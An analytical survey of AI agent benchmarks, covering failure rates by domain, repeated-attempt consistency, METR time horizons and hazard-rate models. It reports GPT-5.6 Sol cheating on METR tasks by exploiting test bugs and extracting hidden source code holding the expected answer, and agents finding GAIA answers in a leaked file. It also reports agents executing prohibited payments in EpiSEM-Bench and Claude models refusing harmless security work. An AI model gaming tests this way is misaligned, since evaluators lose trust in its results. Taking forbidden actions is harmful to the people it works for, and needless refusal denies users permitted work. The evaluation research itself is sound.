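*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 items from games, enterprise software, code, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each model saw a record of an agent's actions and the environment's responses, then predicted the response to the next action, rather than acting as an agent itself. Developers are interested in such predictions because a language model could simulate the environments in which they train agents. Saban and colleagues found the correct response by running the action in software and counted a prediction as a failure if any value in it was wrong. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft another item, but a limit set eleven turns earlier prevented this.

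The table gives each model's failure rate in each domain, with its lowest rate in bold and its highest in italics.

| | Games | Enterprise | Code | Math and science | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 334 | 381 | 526 | 198 | 193 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.0% | **43.6%** | 53.6% | *56.1%* | 55.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.7% | **60.6%** | 75.1% | 82.8% | *86.5%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5† | **52.1%** | 63.8% | 84.6% | *89.9%* | 83.9% |
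| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.3% | **65.9%** | 77.0% | 85.4% | *86.0%* |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | **61.2%** | 76.8% | *85.4%* | 83.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 74.9% | **65.1%** | 75.7% | *85.4%* | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.1% | **64.3%** | 77.2% | *88.4%* | 87.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | **67.1%** | 68.5% | 79.7% | 88.9% | *89.6%* |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | **71.4%** | 77.6% | *84.9%* | 84.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1† | **49.4%** | 73.2% | *92.8%* | 91.4% | 86.0% |
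| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.2% | **69.8%** | 79.1% | 86.9% | *89.6%* |
| GPT-6 Luna | **71.3%** | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.4% | *92.2%* |
| Claude Opus 5† | **67.1%** | 72.2% | *97.0%* | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | **71.9%** | 85.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% | *91.2%* |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | **81.1%** | 87.1% | 82.5% | 90.9% | *92.8%* |
| Kimi K3 | **83.2%** | 85.8% | 84.2% | 88.4% | *93.8%* |
| Inkling | **71.9%** | 90.8% | 92.4% | 90.9% | *96.4%* |
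| Claude Fable 5† | **80.2%** | 89.8% | 99.1% | *99.5%* | 95.9% |
| Digital World Model | **84.7%** | 97.4% | *97.7%* | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| Laguna S2.1 | **96.1%** | 97.6% | 97.9% | *98.5%* | 97.9% |

† These four models refused many items, and refusals count as failures.

All 20 models did best in games or enterprise software, and 17 did worst in dialogue or in mathematics and science. Few had similar failure rates in every domain. After subtracting sampling noise, the between-domain spread is about 11 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and 5 points for GPT-6 Astra. Laguna S2.1 has the most stable rate in the table, with a spread near zero, but only because it fails at least 96% of the time in every domain.

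With 193 to 526 items per domain, the standard error of each figure is at most about 3.6 points, so Grok 4.6's range of 26 points is far too large to be noise. The evidence that Astra's failure rate varies by domain is weaker. A chi-square test of equal rates gives a p-value of about 0.4% (χ² = 15.3, 4 degrees of freedom), but it assumes that the items are independent. Saban and colleagues generated their items from 62 templates, which they call operators, and items from the same template are likely to resemble one another. If this resemblance increases the variance by a factor of more than 1.6, Astra's p-value rises above 5%. The intervals that Saban and colleagues report also assume independence, because they resampled individual items rather than whole templates.

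The ranking of models by failure rate is partly stable across domains. Astra has the lowest failure rate in all five domains, and Laguna S2.1 has the highest in all five among the 16 models without many refusals. The order of the models between them changes more between some domains than others. For the same 16 models, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.95 between enterprise software and code, but 0.63 between games and enterprise software and 0.54 between games and code. A developer could therefore use results in enterprise software to choose a model for code, but not for games.

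The gap between two models' failure rates can change greatly from one domain to another. Inkling's failure rate is 4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's in games but 30 points higher in enterprise software. On the log-odds scale, the gap changes by about 2.0, more than seven standard errors. This is one of the largest changes among many possible comparisons, but even allowing for that, it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

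### Why a domain can look hard

Much of the difference in failure rates between these domains comes from the kinds of items they contain. Saban and colleagues classified items by how far the effects of the final action reach. At the widest level, L3, the action changes things it doesn't name, as when changing one record also alters others that depend on it. Almost all L3 items are long audits, in which the model has to track hidden values over a long history and then report many of them at once. The 20 models failed on 95% of L3 items but only 57% of items where the action changed nothing.

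| | Failure rate, all models | L3 share of items | Failure rate on L3 items | Adjusted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.2% | 44% | 93.1% | 76.8% |
| Enterprise | 74.5% | 40% | 95.4% | 84.0% |
| Code | 83.8% | 66% | 95.7% | 80.6% |
| Dialogue | 88.2% | 84% | 94.8% | 78.6% |
| Math and science | 88.3% | 87% | 94.5% | 76.8% |

The last column uses a regression to estimate each domain's failure rate if every domain had the same mix of items. The regression adjusts for how far effects reach, how far back in the history the necessary information lies, and whether the correct response is an error message. After this adjustment, mathematics and science goes from the hardest domain to level with the easiest, enterprise software becomes the hardest, and the range across domains shrinks from 16 points to about 7. The adjusted figures are uncertain too, because the estimate for easier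 mathematics and science items depends on the only 26 of that domain's 198 items that are not L3.

Long audits are hard partly because one mistake fails the whole item. GPT-5.5 failed one audit because a single balance and the total were each off by one, although its other 88 values were correct. Across the 51 audits of that type, Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each reported between 74% and 93% of the balances correctly. Grok 4.6 nevertheless failed 22 of the 51, while Astra failed none. Counting wrong values instead of wrong items would make domains with long outputs look much easier.

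The mix of items also helps explain why Inkling and GPT-5.5 change order between domains. In 155 items, the correct response is an error message or a block, and 102 of those are in enterprise software. GPT-5.5 failed on 14% of the 155, compared with 77% for Inkling. If those rates held for the 102 enterprise items, they would account for about 17 points of the 30-percentage-point gap between the models in enterprise software. Inkling's apparent weakness in enterprise software is therefore partly a weakness on this kind of item, which could appear in any domain with enough of them.

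Refusals similarly affect the four Claude models marked with daggers in the table. Saban and colleagues attribute nearly all of these refusals to Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, which can also block harmless security work. The four models together refused at least 74% of code items but at most 24% of game items. This difference is the main reason Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate rises from 49% in games to 93% in code. For a developer who needs an answer, a refusal is as much a failure as a wrong prediction, but the high failure rate is a poor measure of how well the model understands code.

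Faults in the scaffold can also create differences in failure rates that don't reflect the agents' ability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which updates the results of Rabanser and colleagues, describes several that affected GAIA, the benchmark of tasks that need tools such as web search. Agents failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a software component, which raised the failure rate. They could also find the correct answers in a file that the scaffold left accessible or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, which lowered the failure rate.

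### Repeated attempts

Rabanser and colleagues use *outcome consistency* to measure how much an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. They run each task several times, calculate the observed success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and Princeton University corrected it after readers reported the error.

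The corrected score depends on the number of runs. If success on a task were a coin toss, the score would average 1/K with K runs, or 0.2 with five, because the observed success rate is seldom exactly half. Agents that fail reliably also score high. In the tracker, the agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, ranks fifth of 15 for outcome consistency. This measure therefore has to be read together with the failure rate, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy.

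*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found that voice agents, which talk with callers and use tools on their behalf, were far from consistent. It tested 12 systems in airline customer service, healthcare human resources and IT support. Each system attempted each of 213 scenarios five times with a simulated caller. An attempt passed on accuracy only if the agent made exactly the right changes to a database, followed its policies and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. With the three domains weighted equally, failure rates ranged from 49.6% for a system built on GPT-5.4 to 83.7% for GPT-Realtime-mini.

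The GPT-5.4 system passed 81% of scenarios at least once in five tries, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 22%. Even that estimate is probably too high, because Bogavelli and colleagues raise each scenario's observed success rate to the fifth power, which on average overestimates the chance of passing every try. If a system had a 50% chance of passing each attempt at every scenario, its true chance of passing all five would be about 3%, but this method would give about 11%.

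Bogavelli and colleagues also divided the variation in scores within each domain into differences between scenarios, differences between tries at the same scenario, and inconsistency in the judge. Differences between tries accounted for the most variance, at least 40% on every measure. By contrast, Luettgau and colleagues found that most GAIA tasks either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Trying again would therefore often help after a voice agent failed, but seldom after a failure on GAIA.

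EVA-Bench can detect only large differences between domains. Its three domains average 71 scenarios each. For the stronger systems, the 95% intervals around failure rates across all three domains extend about 5 percentage points in each direction. If the domains are similar in size and variability, the interval for one domain is about √3 times as wide, or 8 to 9 points in each direction. A system's failure rates in two domains would have to differ by roughly 11 to 13 points to be distinguishable from noise.

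Among the seven systems that convert the caller's speech to text before a language model reads it, those that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately also completed more tasks in all three domains. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 in each domain. This pattern could support *predictable variation*, since a company could measure transcription accuracy in a new domain before testing the whole agent there. However, with only seven systems, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.98.

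### Changed conditions and stated confidence

The conditions of a call can matter as much as its subject. Bogavelli and colleagues repeated part of the test with a French-accented caller, with coffee shop noise, and with both. For systems that rely on transcription, task completion fell by an average of 10 points with the accent and 19 points with both. Systems that process speech directly lost less than 5 points on average with both. Each comparison used 90 scenarios, 30 per domain, with three tries per scenario. The accented caller also had a different voice from the original caller, so the accent may not be responsible for the whole drop.

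Rabanser and colleagues define *robustness* as an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. They change conditions by making tools fail, altering details such as the order of fields in a database response, and rephrasing the instructions. In the tracker, most agents score close to 1 when tools fail, but scores for rephrased instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96. A ratio of success rates can make a large rise in failures look small. If an agent with a 95% success rate scores 0.90, its failure rate has risen from 5% to 14.5%, almost threefold. For an agent with an 80% success rate, the same score means a rise from 20% to 28%.

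*Predictability* concerns how well an agent's stated confidence predicts when it will fail. The main measure is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The tracker also reports *discrimination*, the chance that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, scores 0.81 on the first measure and 0.54 on the second. Stating 80% confidence on every task would have raised its first score to about 0.84. Its stated confidence would give a company little help in deciding which cases to send to a person.

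Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. According to Princeton University, whether newer models improve on this score depends on the benchmark. Newer models made small gains on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, changed in different directions on the two benchmarks and sometimes got worse.

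These results are weak evidence about the effect of domain itself, because GAIA and τ-bench differ in tools, task format and grading criteria as well as subject. The cleaned version of τ-bench's airline set also has only 26 tasks. With one try at each, a 75% success rate would have a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, and repeated tries reduce only part of that error.

### Unsafe actions

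Rabanser and colleagues leave *safety* out of the average because a high average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. A language model checks each task for violations, such as exposing personal data or charging a customer the wrong amount, and rates how serious they are. In the tracker, the share of tasks with a violation ranges from 1% to 33% across the 15 agents. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violations.

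*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe actions that agents take because they lack a fact they need. It contains 300 pairs of tasks, 50 in each of six domains. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request, but the action is allowed in one and prohibited in the other. In a finance pair, for example, the agent is asked to pay $42,800, and the approver's limit is $50,000 in one version and $30,000 in the other. The researchers hid facts such as this limit from the agent but told it nothing false. In some runs, the agent could recover the hidden facts with a separate audit tool.

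The *critical unsafe commit rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent carries out the prohibited action at least once while necessary facts are missing. The second rate, *paired useful recovery*, measures how often the agent looks up the missing facts and then acts correctly in both versions, refusing the prohibited action and completing the allowed one. An agent that refuses everything scores 0% on both rates, which is the best possible score on the first and the worst on the second.

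The table shows how often ten agents carried out prohibited actions. The third column of figures is the critical unsafe commit rate.

| | All facts available | Facts missing, average attempt | Facts missing, at least once | Audit tool available, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 5.3% | 15.7% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 18.5% | 45.7% | 9.3% |
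| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 27.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 31.6% | 65.0% | 19.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 28.0% | 47.9% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 59.3% | 61.7% | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 62.7% | 69.5% | 88.3% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 84.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

Comparing the first and third columns would exaggerate the effect of missing facts. Each agent tried each prohibited task once with all the facts but several times with different facts missing, and the third column counts a task if any of those several attempts was unsafe. GPT-6-Luna's rate per attempt rises from 3.0% to 7.9% when facts are missing, much less than the rise to 21.0% in the third column. The third column also puts the safest agents at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues stopped trying combinations of missing facts once an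 agent had acted unsafely. As a result, GPT-6-Luna made about ten attempts per task, while Qwen3-14B made between three and four.

Hiding facts from the agents raised their rates of unsafe actions but barely changed their ranking. Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash change places between the first two columns, and their rates with all facts available, 16 and 12 tasks out of 300, are too close to rank. However, an agent's rate with all facts available is a poor predictor of how much that rate rises when facts are hidden. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rate per attempt rises more than fourfold, while GLM-4.7-Flash's barely changes because it was already acting unsafely on three-quarters of the tasks.

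The ranking changes with the definition of failure. GPT-6-Luna has the lowest unsafe commit rate, but its paired useful recovery is 30.5%, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6-Luna often stops even when it has all the facts and the action is allowed, and it completed only 51% of such tasks.

Both agents' recovery rates also vary by domain. GPT-6-Luna achieved paired useful recovery 53.2% of the time in finance but only 10.1% in commerce, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash achieved it 84.3% of the time in finance and 42.2% in cloud operations. These appear to be each agent's best and worst domains. If so, a buyer could not find one agent's weakest domain by testing the other.

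Differences this large are credible with fifty pairs per domain. Each agent's gap of about 42 or 43 points would be around five standard errors if the pairs were independent. They are not fully independent, because each domain consists of ten families of tasks that share a safety rule and a set of tools. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within families, the gaps would still be about three standard errors. The gaps would be less convincing if nearly all the tasks in a family succeeded or failed together, especially since they are between the extremes of six domains.

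For single families, recovery rates range from 0% to 100% for both agents. The range is this wide partly because 54 of the 60 families contain only five pairs. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the same 58.4% chance of success on every pair, and each pair either succeeded or failed, about four families would have a perfect score by chance alone, and at least one family would more likely than not have no successes.

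## Whether the failure rate per unit of task length is constant

Agents fail more often in some domains partly because the tasks there are longer, as with the audits that Saban and colleagues used. Even if an agent fails much more often on long tasks than on short ones, its chance of failing in each minute of work could be constant. That number would then be enough to calculate its failure rate on tasks of any length.

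### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model to explain data from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the shorter length on which it succeeds 80% of the time. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so neither horizon is the time the agent takes.

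The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not failed yet. In Ord's model it is constant, and the minutes are minutes of human time. If the agent gets through each minute with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability qᵗ. At the 50% horizon, h, this probability is one half, so q = 2^(−1/h) and

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, which is why Ord calls h a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success is t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

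A constant hazard rate would make sense if a task consisted of many steps, equal or not, that each had an independent chance of failure, and the agent had to get them all right. An hour-long task would then have the same chance of success whether we treated it as one piece of work or as six ten-minute pieces. This model also implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

Ord acknowledged that his evidence was only suggestive. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The best of these agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would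 imply 6% at 12 hours if their failure rate were constant, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

### METR's curve and the published figures

METR fits a logistic curve with two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h and a slope β. A note on its modeling assumptions by METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of failure are (t/h)^β, where t is task length and h is the 50% horizon, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 2^β. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and less if β is lower. When β is 1 or lower, an agent fails more often on short tasks than it would at a constant failure rate, and less often on very long ones.

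*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. The table compares this prediction with several estimates, including two from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which refitted METR's data.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
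|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite, METR's first estimate | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite, Zhao | 132 min | 33 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded suite, Zhao | 294 min | 52 min | 95 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded suite, METR | 719 min | about 70 min | 231 min |

The 80% horizons in Zhao's rows are calculated from his fitted slopes, and the Opus 4.6 horizon from an adjusted figure and a percentage change in METR's note.

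METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence against a constant rate. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a third of the 93 minutes that a constant rate would predict from the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. But METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes, and at 110 minutes a constant rate would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. The estimate also predates a correction. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Zhao's refit, without this penalty, brings the 80% horizon much closer to the prediction. The correction probably accounts for only part of the change in the 50% horizon, because it reduced METR's estimates for recent models by at most 20%. Zhao also left out tasks with only one run.

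Opus 4.6 is a better test because its figures include the correction, and its 80% horizon is still less than a third of what a constant rate predicts. Much of the gap seems to come from occasional failures on very easy tasks. At a constant rate with a 12-hour half-life, the model would fail only about one five-minute task in 200. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the fitted 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for failures on short tasks.

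METR points out that it reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve rather than measuring each separately, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Comparing 27 with 93 therefore means comparing the fitted curve's slope with the slope that a constant failure rate implies.

### How a mixture of tasks produces the gap

A suite can have a shallow slope even if the hazard rate on each task is constant. Suppose 40% of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% are easy, with a half-life of 1,100 minutes. These numbers are invented to match METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5.

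| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | One constant rate, half-life 289 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 79% | 99% | 91% | 98% |
| 27 min | 54% | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| 60 min | 25% | 96% | 68% | 87% |
| 289 min | 0.1% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,100 min | 0% | 50% | 30% | 7% |

The mixture of easy and hard tasks has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. Among short tasks, nearly all the failures are on hard ones. Among 289-minute tasks, the agent fails almost every hard one, so the overall success rate depends on the easy ones and declines slowly as length increases. Someone who saw only the combined results would calculate a hazard rate of almost 1% per minute for the shortest tasks and under 0.07% per minute at 289 minutes, even though no task's rate had changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his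 2025 paper.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant failure rate, six attempts at a task would all have the same result less than 7% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

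An agent therefore does not have one hazard rate for all tasks, even within METR's suite. In the invented example, a company that had only hard tasks would find that the agent's horizon was 30 minutes, not 289. It is still an open question whether the rate is constant within each task.

### Whether the rate changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) objected that hazard rates in other fields are seldom constant. People, for example, have a high risk of death in infancy, then a long period of low risk, then a rising risk in old age. He fitted a *Weibull* curve to METR's data, which adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

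chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

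The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 300 minutes, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 16 seconds. Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve, and that the data do not show which is right. METR tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

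METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than it has at all lengths combined. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Hamilton's result does not show that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same curve. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β no greater than 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant rate. The same curve could also come from tasks whose rates all rise. METR could not distinguish these possibilities by measuring the curve more precisely.

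Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the rate is constant. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². In Ord's model, which assumes a constant rate, p² is also the chance of success on a task of the same kind that is twice as long. So if the rate is constant, the share of 30-minute tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the success rate of single runs on 60-minute tasks, which is 68% in the invented example. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. If each task's rate rises with length, the chance of success falls from high to low over a narrower range of lengths. The agent then succeeds almost always or almost never on more of the tasks, so repeated runs agree more often.

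Zhao found more agreement between repeated runs of a task than a constant failure rate predicts. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, requiring two successes instead of one lowered the success rate as much as making the task about 1.35 times as long (95% interval 1.1 to 1.7), whereas a constant rate predicts a factor of 2. Runs launched together might agree for unrelated reasons, such as a shared fault in the testing software, but the intervals for all five of the strongest models in that dataset still excluded 2 when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. These results point toward failure rates that rise during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

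The result is much less certain on METR's expanded suite. Zhao could compare runs from different batches for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five had intervals that excluded a constant rate. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten models' intervals excluded a constant rate. The method also treats an hour-long task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. Agents might fail more on long tasks because those tasks are harder from the start, even if the failure rate doesn't rise as they work. Testers would have to run the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

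Human time may be a poor unit of length for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between task length and difficulty to be nonlinear, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a 15-minute horizon would succeed on 91% of 2-minute tasks but only 25% of 30-minute tasks. The recorded lengths are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths researchers estimated without a successful human attempt are within a factor of four.

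### Horizons in other domains

A constant failure rate within one task suite would not show what the rate is in another kind of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared domains using nine existing benchmarks. The results are now out of date, since Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks in early 2026, but they are still useful for comparing domains at one point in time.

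| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful estimate | not applicable |

In Ord's model, a horizon 50 times shorter means a hazard rate 50 times higher. An agent with a 100-minute horizon has a 0.7% chance of failing in each minute of human time, while one with a two-minute horizon has a 29% chance. METR suggests that poor tools may explain part of the difference, because inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

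Video length barely predicted failure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. On SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was used as a substitute for human time, and it had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job.

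For many benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. It therefore assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then used the estimated length of each task to find the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the actual score.

This works well only when the score is close to 50%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of a set of ten-minute tasks. With METR's assumed slope, its horizon is about 50 minutes. If each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by 3.3, the horizon would be 22 minutes. If it multiplied them by only 1.28, the horizon would be nearly eight hours. With a score of 50%, the horizon would be ten minutes whatever the slope.

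METR found that, on its own suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. That test favored the shortcut because the assumed slope came from the same suite. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a steeper slope, the shortcut overestimated how fast horizons were growing.

The weakest estimates are those for OSWorld, WebArena (a test of using websites) and the mathematics test MATH, for which METR said it still needed results on individual tasks. METR was especially uncertain about OSWorld. Horizons for computer use were probably much shorter, since the OSWorld and WebArena estimates both show this, but the factor of 40 to 100 is rough. The video result doesn't have this weakness, because METR could compare success rates directly at different lengths.

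METR has since repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and it expects differences that large across economically valuable work in general. In January 2026 it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that across a broad range of work tasks, how long a task takes people was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded at it. In work of that kind, an agent's horizon would do little to predict whether it can do a particular task.

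### How much the horizon depends on METR's suite

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a few machine-learning problems that involve optimization, which Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at.

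Evidence is sparser at the task lengths that matter most for the best models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the frontier advanced during 2025. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated, and since May its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

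### When cheating counts as failure

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

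| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Failure on an 8-hour task at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 39% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 7.5% |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given | under 2% |

The last column applies Ord's formula to METR's horizons. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across the reasonable curves METR fitted. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust and used other benchmark results to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

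For a company that wants working software, a program that cheats to pass its tests is a failure, so the standard method is the closest to what the company needs. That method could understate Sol's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed without cheating, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so even a company that agrees with METR's definition of failure could see a different failure rate with its own instructions.

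## How much variation comes from the model, the domain and their combination

If a scaffold's prompts can change how often a model cheats, part of the measured failure rate comes from the scaffold rather than the model. The domain, the particular tasks in the test, and combinations such as one model's weakness in one domain also affect the rate. Testers can estimate how much variation comes from each source with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. They can then calculate whether a conclusion would hold in another test, and whether more tasks, domains or scaffolds would make it more reliable.

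### Signal, noise and a small example

The tester first decides what to compare, for example models. The *signal* is the variance of the differences between models that would persist in any test of the same kind. The *noise* is the variance from everything else that could change the comparison. The *generalizability coefficient* is the signal's share of the total:

coefficient = signal / (signal + noise)

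Suppose three more invented models attempt so many items in each of four domains that sampling noise is negligible.

| | Geography | Medicine | Law | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F fails | 8% | 8% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| G fails | 11% | 17% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
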